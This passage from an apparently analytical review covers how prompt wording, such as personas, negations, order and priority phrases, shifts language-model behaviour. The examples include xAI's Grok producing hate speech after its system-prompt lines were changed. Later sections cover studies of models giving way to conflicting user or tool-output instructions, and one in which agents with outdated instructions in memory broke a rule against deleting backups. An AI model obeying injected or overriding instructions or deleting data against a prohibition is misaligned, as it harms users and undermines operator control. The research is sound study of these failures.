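To find the responsible text, xAI ran *ablations*, which means removing parts of the instructions and checking how the output changes. It named three lines, which the programmer Willison (2025) reproduces on his blog:

- Grok should "tell it like it is" and not be "afraid to offend people who are politically correct".
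- It should understand the "tone, context and language" of a post and reflect them in its response.
- It should reply "just like a human", keep the reply engaging, and not repeat information from the post.

xAI said these lines made Grok ignore its core values in some circumstances in order to be engaging. They also made it reinforce views already present in a thread, including hate speech. xAI removed the old instructions, restructured the system and published the new system prompt.

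The ablation is unusually direct evidence about a deployed product, but xAI's explanation gives no rates or numbers of trials. One line might have been enough to cause the problem, or it might have required all three. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, reports that xAI had also updated Grok's public instructions over the July 4 weekend, telling it not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt*, reports that the update also told Grok to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media are biased. This update may have contributed, perhaps by strengthening the effect of the restored lines.

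The three lines involved in the incident may have selected a persona. Someone who enjoys offending people, writes like an ordinary user and matches the tone of an extremist thread is probably an extremist, and the internet text used to train models includes many such people. Alternatively, Grok's character may have stayed the same while the lines overrode its other rules. This is closer to xAI's own description, in which Grok prioritized matching earlier posts over responding responsibly. The second line was an instruction to reflect a post's tone, so in hateful threads Grok was partly following its instructions.

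The readings make different predictions. If the lines selected a persona, Grok should also have changed in threads with nothing extreme to imitate, and on questions that no safety rule covers, such as its taste in films. If the lines overrode other rules, Grok's behavior should have changed mainly where matching a post meant breaking a rule, and a sentence giving its values priority over tone should have prevented most of the harm. If xAI had limited how far the model moved along persona directions, and this had stopped the hateful replies while Grok still matched the tone of harmless posts, that would support the persona reading.

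The public evidence is too thin to decide whether the model's persona changed. Engadget reports that some replies contained unprompted Nazi references, which slightly favors a change of persona. The name "MechaHitler" seems to favor it too, but a model can pick up a name in other ways. Willison records xAI's July 15 explanation that Grok 4, when asked for its surname, had searched the web and found the viral "MechaHitler" meme.

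### Changing a judgment without changing the character

Wording can also shift a model's judgments without suggesting a character. Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *How Prompts Move Language Model Behavior*, gave three small models pairs of sentences and asked how the second related to the first. It could follow from the first (entailment), conflict with it (contradiction), or do neither (neutral). One prompt presented the three labels evenly, and each of three others emphasized one label. The correct answers stayed the same. The table shows the share of pairs with a given correct label that each model identified, first with the even prompt and then with the prompt that emphasized that label:

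| Emphasized label | SmolLM2 1.7B | Qwen3 4B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | 91.6% → 99.4% | 87.4% → 88.0% | 91.0% → 89.2% |
| Contradiction | 28.9% → 44.6% | 80.7% → 97.0% | 18.7% → 45.2% |
| Neutral | 22.2% → 52.7% | 89.2% → 97.0% | 77.2% → 96.4% |

Eight of the nine changes went in the direction of the emphasis, but models often got worse at recognizing other labels. Emphasizing uncertainty made Qwen better at recognizing neutral pairs, but the share of contradictions it found fell from 80.7% to 53.6%, and its overall accuracy fell from 85.8% to 75.4%. Emphasizing contradiction raised Mistral's accuracy from 62.4% to 71.0%, because the model had been missing most contradictions.

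A second experiment tested *salience*, the emphasis a prompt gives to particular information. The models checked claims against a fixed set of sentences. When the prompt stressed evidence against a claim, Mistral rejected 29.9% of false claims, up from 10.8%, but accepted 37.7% of true ones, down from 70.7%. The same prompt changed Qwen's figures by less than 3 points. Asking the models to identify the evidence first had little effect on how well they chose it. In a third experiment, presenting multi-step questions as different kinds of problem mostly had small effects on the answers.

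Kim and colleagues used only one wording for each emphasis, so they can't separate the effect of the emphasis from that of the particular words. Still, the consistent direction in the first experiment is hard to explain as noise. That result also suggests that the line telling Grok to "tell it like it is" may have changed what counted as a good reply rather than who seemed to be writing it.

### Why role prompts rarely improve accuracy

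Telling a model that it is an expert usually doesn't make its answers more accurate, even though personas affect its behavior in other ways. Zheng, Pei and colleagues (2023), in *When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful*, tried 162 roles on 2,410 factual questions with four families of models and found no improvement over using no role.

Later studies found small effects in both directions. In *Principled Personas*, Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) tested nine open models on 27 tasks with clear right answers. Expert personas helped or made no significant difference in 78% to 100% of tasks, depending on the model and the kind of expert. But in *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026) found that accuracy on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, fell from 71.6% with no persona to 68.0% with a very short expert persona and 66.3%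 with a long one.

Irrelevant persona details sometimes lowered accuracy more than expert personas raised it. Luz de Araujo and colleagues told models that they had a certain name or favorite color, and accuracy fell by almost 30 points in the worst case. That figure probably overstates the typical effect. It comes from the most harmful of 12 names or six colors, so part of it may be chance, and the rigid matching used to score answers may have added errors. But names and colors also lowered accuracy on average, and larger models were no more robust. Telling the model to ignore irrelevant attributes, or having it answer first without the persona, helped only models with at least 70 billion parameters.

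Tone and values are easier to change. Luz de Araujo and Roth (2024), in *Helpful assistant or fruitful facilitator?*, compared 162 personas with 30 paraphrases of "a helpful assistant", which show how much variation comes from wording alone. The personas produced more variation than the paraphrases in all seven models, on questions about values as well as facts. In *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (2026), giving four recent models a persona from a particular country shifted their answers to value questions by 0.19 to 0.22 on a scale from 0 to 1. The answers ended up only 0.02 to 0.06 closer to those of the people they were supposed to represent, so the shift was often in the wrong direction or too large.

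Hu and colleagues found a similar contrast between knowledge and manner. A "Safety Monitor" persona raised the refusal rate on one set of harmful requests from 53.2% to 70.9%, although that persona is close to an instruction to refuse. When a language model scored answers to open-ended questions, expert personas raised the ratings for extracting information by 0.65 points and lowered those for coding by 0.65. In one case, a writing persona turned a brief email into a longer one with a subject line and specific questions, and its rating rose from 7 to 9 out of 10.

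Hu and colleagues suggest that models learn facts mainly in pre-training and style mainly in post-training. A persona prompt may therefore make a model follow instructions more closely but recall facts less well. The greater loss with longer personas fits this idea, but the extra text could also explain it. Testing equally long text that describes no persona would help distinguish the two explanations.

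A simpler explanation is that the persona serves as evidence about who is speaking. A historian and a plumber would usually both say that the capital of France is Paris, so knowing which of them is answering barely changes the prediction. They might differ a great deal in tone or political opinion, which the question doesn't determine. An expert persona also can't supply a fact that the model never learned. It could help when the model would otherwise imitate a common mistake, but post-training already pushes the default assistant toward correct answers.

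Accuracy can also miss changes in the model's preferences. A shift in log-odds that could reverse an answer about values has little effect on a factual question when the model already gives one answer a probability near 1. *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?* (2026) instead compares two prompts that differ in one attribute, such as high or low tolerance for risk, and measures the change in the log-odds between two answers.

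## What happens when an instruction says "not"

Models sometimes do what an instruction tells them not to do. In some of these cases the model *under-reacts*, meaning the ban makes the forbidden output less likely, but not by enough. In others the ban causes *priming*, where naming the forbidden thing makes it more likely than if the prompt had never mentioned it. The difference matters to prompt writers because priming would be a reason not to mention the thing at all. They can tell the two apart by running the same prompt without the ban and comparing how often the output appears.

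### A ban on one word

*Semantic Gravity Wells* (Rana, 2026) compares how Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with 7 billion parameters, responds to 2,500 prompts with and without a ban on a particular word. Each prompt has one natural single-word answer, such as "Paris" for "The capital of France is". The prompts cover idioms, facts, everyday knowledge, descriptions and surreal sentences. Rana kept a prompt only if another language model, which hadn't seen the intended word, also gave that word as its best answer. Both versions of each prompt ask for exactly one English word, and the second adds a sentence such as "Do not use the word 'Paris' anywhere in your answer." Rana sampled 16 answers to each prompt with the ban, or 40,000 in total, at temperature 1.

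Rana's main measure is *semantic pressure*, P₀, the probability that the answer's first word is the forbidden one when there is no ban:

P₀ = Σ_v P(v | prompt) × P(word ends | prompt, v)

The sum covers the word's forms v, with and without capitals and a leading space, because they have different tokens. The second factor excludes longer words such as "Parisian". The same calculation for the prompt with the ban gives P₁.

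The model broke the ban more often when the pressure was higher:

| P₀ | Prompts | Answers containing the forbidden word |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.2 | 1,004 | 5.4% |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 165 | 14.1% |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 146 | 21.4% |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 282 | 21.9% |
| 0.8 or above | 903 | 43.9% |

Rana fitted a curve to all 40,000 answers, where σ is the sigmoid function:

p(violation) = σ(−2.95 + 2.76 · P₀)

At P₀ = 0.1 this gives σ(−2.67), or 6%, so the ban lowers the word's log-odds by about 0.5. At P₀ = 0.9 it gives σ(−0.47), or 39%, which is a drop of about 2.7. The ban has more effect on likely words, but their initial probability is so high that the model still often uses them.

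The curve predicts the average for a group of prompts much better than the result for any one prompt. The ban failed on 438 of the 903 prompts with the highest pressure, meaning the model's most likely answer still contained the forbidden word. It lowered the word's probability by only 0.19 on average in these failures, compared with 0.90 in the 465 successes. Part of this gap follows from the definition of failure, since a word must keep a high probability to remain the most likely answer. Even so, the average of 44% doesn't show that the ban worked almost completely on about half of these prompts and weakly on the rest.

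### Where successes and failures diverge

Rana used the logit lens to follow the probability of the word's first token through the model's 28 layers, numbered 0 to 27. Without the ban, high-pressure successes and failures looked almost the same, ending at 0.93 and 0.94. With the ban, the probability stayed near zero in both groups through layer 21, then rose over layers 22 to 27 to 0.22 in the successes and 0.86 in the failures.

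In the last layer, the feed-forward network added 9.7 to the forbidden word's logit when the ban worked and 12.4 when it failed. Attention subtracted 1.2 when the ban worked and 0.8 when it failed, a much smaller difference.

To test whether these layers cause the difference, Rana used activation patching on 125 successes and 125 failures. One layer at a time, Rana took the residual stream at the last position of the prompt with the ban and replaced it with the one from the prompt without the ban. Up to layer 17, this changed the banned word's probability by less than 0.01, because information about the ban could still reach later layers from other positions.

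In successful cases, patching raised the word's probability by at most 0.07 through layer 25, by 0.24 at layer 26 and by 0.38 at layer 27. The last figure had to match the effect of removing the ban, because replacing the final layer's vector replaces the prediction itself. The small effect through layer 25 suggests that the last two layers can apply most of the suppression even after patching has erased the ban's earlier effects at that position.

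In failures, patching lowered the word's probability by up to 0.15, so the residual stream made the forbidden word more likely with the ban than without it, which is a sign of priming. But Rana chose similar numbers of prompts from each range of pressure, which overrepresents low-pressure failures, where priming is most common.

This is a detailed account of one small model giving single-word answers. Larger models, longer answers and less precise bans may behave differently.

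### Whether naming the word backfires

The ban raised the word's probability (P₁ > P₀) in 27% of Rana's 624 failures and 13% of the 1,876 successes, or about 170 failures and 240 successes. So even when naming the word made it more likely, the model usually still avoided it. The more common problem was that the ban had too little effect. It lowered the probability by more than 0.1 but not by enough in 40% of failures, and changed it little in the remaining 33%.

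Priming mattered most for words the model was unlikely to say anyway, but banning such a word had almost no effect on average. Among the 1,004 low-pressure prompts (P₀ below 0.2), the ban raised the word's probability by an average of 0.41 in the 62 failures and lowered it by 0.02 in the 942 successes. Because there were far more successes, the two effects roughly cancel. The average over all the low-pressure prompts is a fairer test than the failures alone, which almost had to involve an increase because a word with a probability below 0.2 can rarely be a model's first choice.

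The model attended more to the forbidden word than to "Do not", a possible sign of priming, in 90% of failures but also in 93% of successes, so this measure does not help predict whether the ban will fail. The first version of Rana's paper did not report how often such signs appeared in successes. Rana has since corrected this and several other errors and rerun all the experiments.

Other studies have looked for an equivalent of the "white bear" effect, in which people told not to think of something think of it more. Mann, Saxena and Tandon (2025), in *Don't Think of the White Bear*, placed different kinds of text after a ban and measured how accessible the forbidden concept became. They report a rebound immediately after the ban, which grew when the following text was longer or rich in meaning. Repetitive text helped suppress the concept. *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer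 Language Models* (2026) found a weaker pattern. A forbidden concept was far easier to detect in a model's activations than one the prompt never mentioned, but harder than one it mentioned without a ban. Detecting the concept doesn't show that the ban will backfire, since a model needs some representation of a word to avoid it.

Naming forbidden words in a prompt helps a model avoid them when it would otherwise use them. *Don't Say It!* (Candussio, Padovani and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 194 cards from an Italian version of Taboo, a game in which players describe a word without using any of the related words on a list. Gemma 3 4B avoided all the forbidden words and their variants in 34.0% of its descriptions when the prompt omitted the list, and in 91.2% when the prompt included it. Without reasoning, gpt-oss-20b improved from 24.7% to 72.2%, and with reasoning it reached 97.4%. Blocking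 the forbidden tokens during generation, which doesn't depend on the model following an instruction, raised Gemma's score to 98.5%.

Rana's and Candussio's results are compatible. Without a ban, a Taboo player would very likely use the forbidden words, so a ban can prevent many mistakes. When a skill file bans something the agent would almost never do, the ban can prevent very few, and at least in Rana's small model it occasionally produced the mistake.

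### Larger models also under-react

*How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (Yoon, Lim and colleagues, 2026) tested models on pairs of questions such as "What is the capital of Spain?" and "What is *not* the capital of Spain?" When a model had answered the original question correctly, it gave the same answer to the negated one in 37% to 71% of cases. The rate was about 40% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 52% for GPT-5.6 Luna. These rates could overstate how often models ignore an ordinary instruction not to do something, because people rarely ask questions like the negated ones and a model may take the "not" for a mistake.

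Models repeated the answer more often when they were more confident in it, which fits Rana's result for semantic pressure. They also tended to give the same answers to different negated questions. For example, a model that tends to answer "Paris" when asked what is not the capital of a country will be right about Spain but wrong about France.

Yoon and colleagues traced how "not" changes the answer in Gemma 3 12B. Its effect first reached the words that specify the kind of answer, such as "the capital of", and then the last position of the prompt, where it shifted the activations in a similar direction for different questions. Subtracting this direction restored the original answer in up to 48.6% of cases. In later layers, "not" weakened the retrieval of the original answer, such as "Madrid", and strengthened a favored alternative, such as "Paris". The model appears to rely on a push away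 from the right answer rather than using its knowledge of that answer to decide what to exclude. This push can be too weak when the right answer has strong support.

*How Language Models Process Negation* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found that six open models under-reacted to "not". The study compared the logits of two possible endings for statements such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a". Adding "not" shifted the difference between the logits in the right direction for 95% to 98% of the prompts, but the models preferred the right ending for only 45% to 58% of the negated prompts, compared with 92% to 97% of the positive ones. When the original preference was strong, the shift was usually too small to change the answer.

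The two studies of internal layers point to different causes of failure. Zhou and colleagues raised accuracy on negated prompts by 8 to 21 points by disabling attention in the later layers, which suggests that attention there promotes the wrong answer. They report the best result over all starting layers, so the gain may be somewhat inflated. In Rana's experiment, late attention opposed the forbidden word and the feed-forward networks promoted it. The difference may come from the models or the task, since completing a statement that contains "not" isn't the same as following a ban.

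Some small models seem to ignore "not" when they judge moral dilemmas. In *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance* (2026), small open models endorsed an action 24% of the time when the prompt said that someone "should" do it and 77% when it said "should not". A model with a stable opinion would endorse the action equally often under both wordings. If rejecting "should not do X" counts as endorsing X, a model that overlooked the "not" would go from 24% to 76%, which is close to the observed 77%. *Syntactic Framing Fragility* (2026) reports a similar rise for open models, from 28.7% to 80.4%, but a smaller rise for US commercial models, from 24.8% to 40.2%, and a fall for Chinese ones, from 30.6% to 26.8%.

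### "Only", "except", "unless" and double negatives

A ban can also fail because the model misjudges its *scope*, the part of the request that the negation covers. A single word can change the scope considerably:

| Instruction | What it forbids | What it allows or requires |
|---|---|---|
| "Do not delete the logs" | Deleting any of the logs | Nothing further |
| "Delete only the debug logs" | Deleting other logs | Requires deleting the debug logs |
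| "Do not delete any logs except the debug logs" | Deleting other logs | Allows deleting the debug logs |
| "Do not delete the logs unless the audit is closed" | Deleting logs while the audit is open | Allows deleting them afterward |
| "Do not delete all the logs" | Deleting every log | Seems to allow deleting some |
| "Do not leave the logs undeleted" | Keeping the logs | Requires deleting them |

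"Do not do A unless B" means that if B is false, A is forbidden:

¬B → ¬A

"Don't do A unless B is true" doesn't require A whenever B is true. For example, an agent told not to delete the logs unless the audit has ended would be wrong to treat the end of the audit as an order to delete them.

The clearest failures with "except" come from robots. Li, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Tell Robot What Not to Do*, give the example of a robot that hands over a knife when asked for any tool except the knife. They tested π0.5, a model that turns images and instructions into movements, after training it only on positive instructions. In simulation, it succeeded on 2.6% of instructions that excluded an object, property or location. Choosing objects at random would probably have succeeded more often, so the model may have tended to choose whatever the instruction named. Additional training on negated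 instructions, which required no new robot demonstrations, raised its success rate to 88%, so the low initial rate reflects a gap in training rather than a limit of the model.

An exception may also weaken a ban by giving an agent a condition to reason about. *Revoked but Still Authoritative* (2026) tested agents whose memory contained outdated instructions to do things the prompt prohibited. Agents broke a rule against deleting backups in 46.1% of trials, compared with 4.6% for the four other prohibitions. Only the backup rule had an exception, which allowed deletion with written approval from the chief information security officer. But the backup case was also the only one in which the outdated instruction included a statement that it took precedence, so the exception may not have caused the failures.

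Evidence is mixed on whether models follow conditional instructions in general less reliably than direct ones. *Do Coding Agents Follow AGENTS.md?* (2026) varied the wording of policies in AGENTS.md, a file that gives coding agents a project's instructions. Claude Opus 5 followed 78.0% of direct instructions and 64.2% of conditional ones. In *Harness-IF*, a test of twelve models described below, conditional rules had a slightly higher success rate than plain commands (79.7% versus 76.0%). The AGENTS.md result is better evidence about wording because *Harness-IF* compared different rules rather than rewordings of the same ones.

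Double negatives add another step because the reader has to cancel one negation against the other. In tests by Zhan and colleagues, models followed the instruction to "avoid" any number of words "other than 8" much less often than "exactly 8". A different wording with "avoid" did about as well as the positive request, so the word itself was not the problem. Making the positive request longer lowered success by 6.7 points, so length also accounts for some of the loss.

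The form of the negation can matter too. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) found that accuracy differed greatly depending on whether a negation was a prefix, as in "unlikely", or the separate word "not", even though the content was the same.

### Bans and requirements in coding agents

Current coding agents break bans slightly less often than they neglect requirements. *Harness-IF* (Huang, Que and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve leading models as coding agents, with 25 to 35 rules at a time in their prompts and project files. The models broke rules that forbade an action or set an upper limit 20.8% of the time, and rules that required an action or set a minimum 23.8% of the time.

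A model's default behavior made a clearer difference. Every model was 3.6 to 7.4 points less accurate on rules that went against its default behavior than on all rules together. Another language model made most of the judgments, and replacing it changed many of them, so the general pattern is more reliable than the exact rates. *Compact Constraint Encoding for LLM Code Generation* (2026) found a gap of 9.3 points between rules that conflicted with a model's coding habits and rules that didn't. These habits resemble Rana's semantic pressure, in that the more likely a behavior is without a rule, the more a ban has to overcome.

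Bans may weaken faster than requirements as a session gets longer. In *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, Gamage (2026) gave agents a list of formatting rules near the start of a debugging session. Mistral Large 3 followed a ban on bullet points in 73% of trials at turn 5 and 33% at turn 16, but it always included a required incident number. Gemma 4 31B showed no such decline.

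Gamage attributes the decline to accumulated text that draws attention away from the rules. That can't be the whole explanation, because the ban and the requirement were in the same document. Each reply with the incident number may give the model an example to copy, while a reply without bullet points contains no visible reminder of the ban. The replies Gamage scored also answered a request for a detailed incident report, which encourages bullet points.

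In *Guardrails Beat Guidance* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), bans seemed to help Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, more than positive rules did. The study tested the agent with 18 rules, removing them one at a time, and measured whether it fixed real software bugs, not whether it followed the rules. Removing any of three bans, such as "do not refactor unrelated code", lowered the success rate by more than 5 points. Removing any of four positive rules, such as "follow code style", raised it by more than 5 points. The other 11 rules made little difference.

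This evidence is weak, because the test used only 35 tasks and the pattern disappears if the threshold is 10 points instead of 5. The ban on installing new dependencies also appeared helpful in this test but was among the three most harmful rules in a second one, in which Zhang and colleagues added each rule alone to 17 tasks that the agent usually solved. A ban may help simply because it rules out a common mistake, and a vague positive rule may hurt because it adds work. If so, a rule's content would matter more than the word "not".

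### Saying what to do instead

Common advice is to replace a ban with a positive instruction, such as "write in paragraphs" instead of "do not use bullet points". The positive version names the desired behavior without mentioning the unwanted one. It can also change the meaning, since a model told to write in paragraphs could still add a short bulleted list.

The best available test partly supports the advice to tell a model what to do rather than what not to do. In *Do Coding Agents Follow AGENTS.md?*, Claude Sonnet 5 and one setup of gpt-oss-120b followed prohibitions significantly less often than direct positive instructions. The other two combinations of model and software showed no such drop, though in one of them the model followed fewer than 1.5% of the policies in any style. *Compact Constraint Encoding for LLM Code Generation* also suggests that "use X" is easier to follow than "do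 not use Y", but it did not compare positive and negative wordings of the same rule.

Telling a model what to do instead may matter more than removing the word "not". *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control* (2026) gave GPT-5.5 and Kimi-K2.6 personas, such as a risk-taker, whose traits also affected unrelated choices like how spicy to make food. An instruction that explained where the trait applied and what to do elsewhere worked better than a simple ban on this spillover. That instruction also contained more information, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of positive versus negative wording.

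A prompt can also include both a prohibition and an alternative. *AgentGuard* (2026) turns coding agents' past mistakes into rules with separate fields for when the rule applies, what not to do, any exceptions, and what to do instead. This format keeps the precision of a ban and makes its scope explicit.

In *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team* (Willison, 2026), Thariq Shihipar says the team now uses fewer "do not do this" instructions because they create a very strong impulse in Claude. They are especially confusing when they conflict with a user's later request. Willison concludes that lists of "don't do X and don't do Y" can lower the quality of the latest models' results. This evidence comes from practitioners' experience, and although the team used internal tests, it gave no figures for the effect of removing bans.

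Their concern is that the model follows bans too rigidly. The team had a similar problem with a positive rule. Cat Wu said that telling the model to always verify user interface changes was wrong for trivial edits, so they replaced the instruction with an explanation of when running the app is useful. The problem comes from stating a rule without its exceptions, and it can occur whether or not the rule contains "not".

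## How single words settle conflicts between instructions

A rule stated without its exceptions will eventually conflict with another rule. Two instructions *conflict* when no single output can satisfy both. The model may then follow one, follow neither, or ask which to follow. The outcome can depend on the *channel* each instruction came through (system prompt, user message or tool output), their order, their emphasis, and words such as "must", "should", "unless" and "takes precedence". When the model is about equally likely to follow either instruction, adding or changing one of these words can switch which one it follows.

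### Two rules in a skill file

Suppose that a skill file for writing release notes contains two lines:

- "Keep the summary under 100 words."
- "Mention every change in the release."

For a release with five changes, the agent can follow both. For a release with 60 it can't, and the file gives no sign of which rule matters more. One added clause settles the question:

| Version of the file | Summary of a release with 60 changes |
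|---|---|
| The two lines alone | Either short or complete |
| First line ends with "unless that would leave out a change" | Complete, however long |
| New line: "If these rules conflict, the word limit takes precedence" | Short, with some changes left out |
| Second line begins with "Try to mention" | Probably short |

The "unless" and "takes precedence" clauses have opposite effects, though neither is longer than nine words. None of the edits should affect the notes for a small release, so a developer who tested them on five changes would see no effect, even though they could produce a completely different summary for a release with 60 changes.

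Conflicts like this can arise when someone adds a rule without checking it against the existing ones. In explaining the Grok incident, xAI described a similar clash between restored lines about tone and the chatbot's core values. *ConInstruct* (2025), a test of requests with contradictory constraints, found that adding a conflicting constraint significantly reduced how often models met the original one. A new line about length can therefore make a model less likely to follow an old line about completeness, even if the new line doesn't mention completeness.

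### Order and message boundaries

When the text doesn't settle a conflict, the order of the two instructions often does. For *Position, Role or Label?*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) had Claude Opus 5 agents write 1,080 scenarios with mutually exclusive instructions, such as different ways to capitalize the field names in a response. They kept the wording of each instruction fixed and changed only how it reached the model. They tested 14 open models, most both with and without written reasoning, for a total of 26 combinations.

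When a message contained two conflicting lines, replies followed the first 72% to 95% of the time, counting only replies that followed one of them. The figure was 88% for Qwen3.5-9B without written reasoning. In that setting, moving a line from first to second would lower its average share of those replies from 88% to 12%, a change of about 4 in log-odds.

When each line had its own message, the first line's share fell by 20 to 61 percentage points, to between 23% and 63%. Models followed the later message more often than the earlier one in 16 of the 26 combinations. People often use a later message to correct an earlier one, and models may have learned to read later messages that way.

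The advantage of coming first within a message may not extend to longer blocks of text. In *Navigating Epistemic Parity in LLM Agents*, Pandey (2026) tested 52 scenarios in which an excerpt from a skill file conflicted with a saved note about the user. In one, the skill required all deployments to go to a new server, while the note recorded that the user's deployments went to the old one. Both appeared in the same part of the prompt. When Pandey moved the skill after the note, closer to the task, three models followed the skill 6 to 28 points more often in conflicts over facts and procedures. In conflicts over format, the same move made both Llama models follow the skill less often and didn't change how often GPT-OSS-20B followed it.

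GPT-OSS-20B was also in the study by Laddha and colleagues, where it favored the first of two lines in the system message 71% of the time. In Pandey's test, it shifted toward the later block by only 6 and 9 points, with at most 39 runs per condition, so those shifts could be chance. The shifts of 17 and 28 points in Llama 3.1 8B are less likely to be chance. Order matters, but a writer can't assume that the model will follow the first rule or the last one.

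### Whether the channel counts

The instruction hierarchy is supposed to make order irrelevant when instructions come from different sources, since the system prompt should outrank the user. To measure how far models respect this, Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Choose Sides*, wrote 41 pairs of opposing constraints that a script can check, such as answering in JSON or in plain English. They tested eight models under four conditions:

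| Condition | System prompt | User message |
|---|---|---|
| A | One rule | Task |
| B | None | One rule and the task |
| C | One rule | The opposing rule and the task |
| D | None | Both rules and the task |

Every model followed the rule at least 94% of the time in conditions A and B, so the rules were easy to follow on their own. In condition C, the share of replies that followed the system prompt ranged from 10% to 96% across models.

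That share doesn't show how much the channel matters, because a model may simply prefer one rule or the rule it reads first. The *System Authority Delta* (SAD) therefore subtracts what the model does when both rules share a channel:

SAD = (share following the system's rule in C) − (share following the same rule, placed first, in D)

If a model follows a rule in 70% of conflicts when it is in the system prompt and in 60% when both rules are in the user's message, its SAD is +0.10. The models fell into three groups:

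| Effect of the system channel | Models |
|---|---|
| Favors the rule | Gemma-4-31B (+0.45), gpt-oss-20b (+0.20), Gemma-4-E4B (+0.19) |
| Little or none | Gemma-3-27B (+0.02), Gemma-4-E2B (−0.03) |
| Works against the rule | Qwen2.5-7B (−0.15), Llama-3.3-70B (−0.26), Llama-3.1-8B (−0.29) |

Gemma-3-27B should score near zero, because its chat format has no separate system role and merges the system prompt into the user's message. Among the three Gemma 4 models, the effect grows with size.

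A negative SAD doesn't necessarily mean that a model gives system prompts less authority than user messages, because condition C also splits the rules between two messages, while condition D keeps them in one. Laddha and colleagues found that such a split greatly reduces the first line's share even when both lines come from the user. The split may explain some or all of the negative scores, and it may make the positive ones too low.

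Laddha and colleagues separated the two effects by placing the same labeled policy first, in either a real system message or a separate user message. In every Qwen model, using the system message made the policy less likely to win, by 5 to 38 points across all tasks. In the two gpt-oss models, it made the policy more likely to win in tasks about format, the order of steps and refusals, by 11 to 26 points, but less likely when the model had to call a tool or write a file, by 11 to 14 points. Chat formats also place tool descriptions in the system message, and having the policy next to them may have contributed to the drop.

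Overall, the gpt-oss models followed a policy placed first in the system message in 63% and 76% of its conflicts with later lines, while the Qwen models did so in only 6% to 42%. OpenAI trained gpt-oss to prioritize system messages over developer messages, and developer messages over user messages, which probably explains part of the difference. But the gpt-oss rates fell by 15 to 30 points when the researchers embedded the instructions in realistic text, including a system prompt of about 200 words.

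### Phrases that claim priority

A writer who can't rely on a model to favor the system prompt can state the priority in words. Balp-Straffon and colleagues surrounded the system prompt's rule with text saying that it "takes absolute priority over any user input" and that the model should not deviate. The added text raised gpt-oss-20b's rate of following the system prompt in conflicts by 27 percentage points, but it had almost no effect on Llama-3.1-8B.

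The two models' different starting rates don't fully explain the difference. A rise of 27 points requires an increase of at least 1.1 in log-odds. Llama followed the system prompt in 10% of conflicts on average, and the same increase would have raised that to about 25%. The phrase therefore probably had less influence on Llama, although an average over 41 conflicts can hide shifts in cases where the model nearly always follows the same rule.

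Similar phrases have uneven effects in other studies. Geng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Control Illusion*, tested models that are now old on conflicts between system and user instructions, with and without an added sentence saying that the model must always follow the system's constraint. Zheng, Balachandran and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Up the Instruction Ladder for Controllable Language Models*, added a three-sentence hint about which prompt takes precedence. Pandey put a directive at the top of the prompt saying that skill files take precedence over saved notes. The table gives the share of conflicts in which the intended instruction won:

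| Phrase | Model | Without | With | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "You must always follow this constraint" (Geng and colleagues) | GPT-4o | 47.0% | 63.8% | +0.7 |
| | Llama 70B | 14.2% | 31.7% | +1.0 |
| | Qwen | 10.1% | 11.8% | +0.2 |
| "the system prompt takes precedence" (Zheng and colleagues) | Qwen3.6-35B | 71.1% | 91.0% | +1.4 |
| | Qwen3-8B | 34.8% | 46.5% | +0.5 |
| | Phi-4-mini-reasoning | 20.2% | 20.0% | 0.0 |
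| "MUST take absolute and total precedence" (Pandey) | Llama 3.3 70B, format | 32% | 83% | +2.3 |
| | GPT-OSS-20B, permissions | 28% | 90% | +3.1 |
| | Llama 3.1 8B, facts | 52% | 41% | −0.4 |

Stronger models usually responded more. The drop in the last row could be due to chance, but the directive failed to make that model comply. The phrases' effects can't be compared directly because each study used its own conflicts and scoring.

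Zheng and colleagues' hint also told the model to think step by step about how the two prompts relate. Even without the hint, the models reasoned before answering, so reasoning in general can't explain the gain, but the request to compare the prompts might. When the prompts agreed, the hint barely changed scores, raising Qwen3.6-35B's from 93.6% to 94.3%. This fits a precedence clause, which should matter only when the prompts conflict.

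### Stronger and more specific wording

*IH-BENCHMARK* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) tested 32 model configurations on conflicting instructions, varying how firmly the system prompt stated a rule. In one kind of conflict, the system prompt forbade a word and the user asked the model to say it. Averaged over 99 scenarios covering many kinds of rule, models kept a plainly stated rule 78.3% of the time, and 93.2% of the time when the prompt added clauses, including one that told them to ignore attempts to override the rule. Qwen 3 235B rose from 33.1% to 70.6%, and GPT-5.4 from 98.4% to 100%.

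A third version also dictated the refusal that the model should give, and the average score fell to 85.0%. The drop doesn't show that the strongest wording backfired, because a reply now had to both keep the rule and give the prescribed refusal to pass. DeepSeek V3.1 fell from 88.6% to 41.1% on this stricter test.

More detailed wording also helped when the conflicting instruction appeared in text returned by a tool. Models kept to the user's request 63.4% of the time when the system prompt didn't mention the risk, 69.3% when it briefly told them not to trust tool outputs, and 76.2% when it explained the risk at length. Without a warning, Grok 4.20 and Amazon's Nova 2 Lite had similar rates, 31.0% and 31.6%, but the long warning raised Grok's to 88.9% and Nova's only to 35.2%. A model's initial compliance is therefore a poor predictor of how it will respond to stronger wording.

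Specific wording may make a model follow a rule more often without making it better at judging when the rule applies. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, tested this with refusals. They wrote eight kinds of system prompt at three levels of clarity. The vague version named a priority, the explicit one stated when it applied, and the third also said what to do in uncertain cases. They tested 13 models on safe and unsafe requests and calculated two quantities from *signal detection theory*:

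d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

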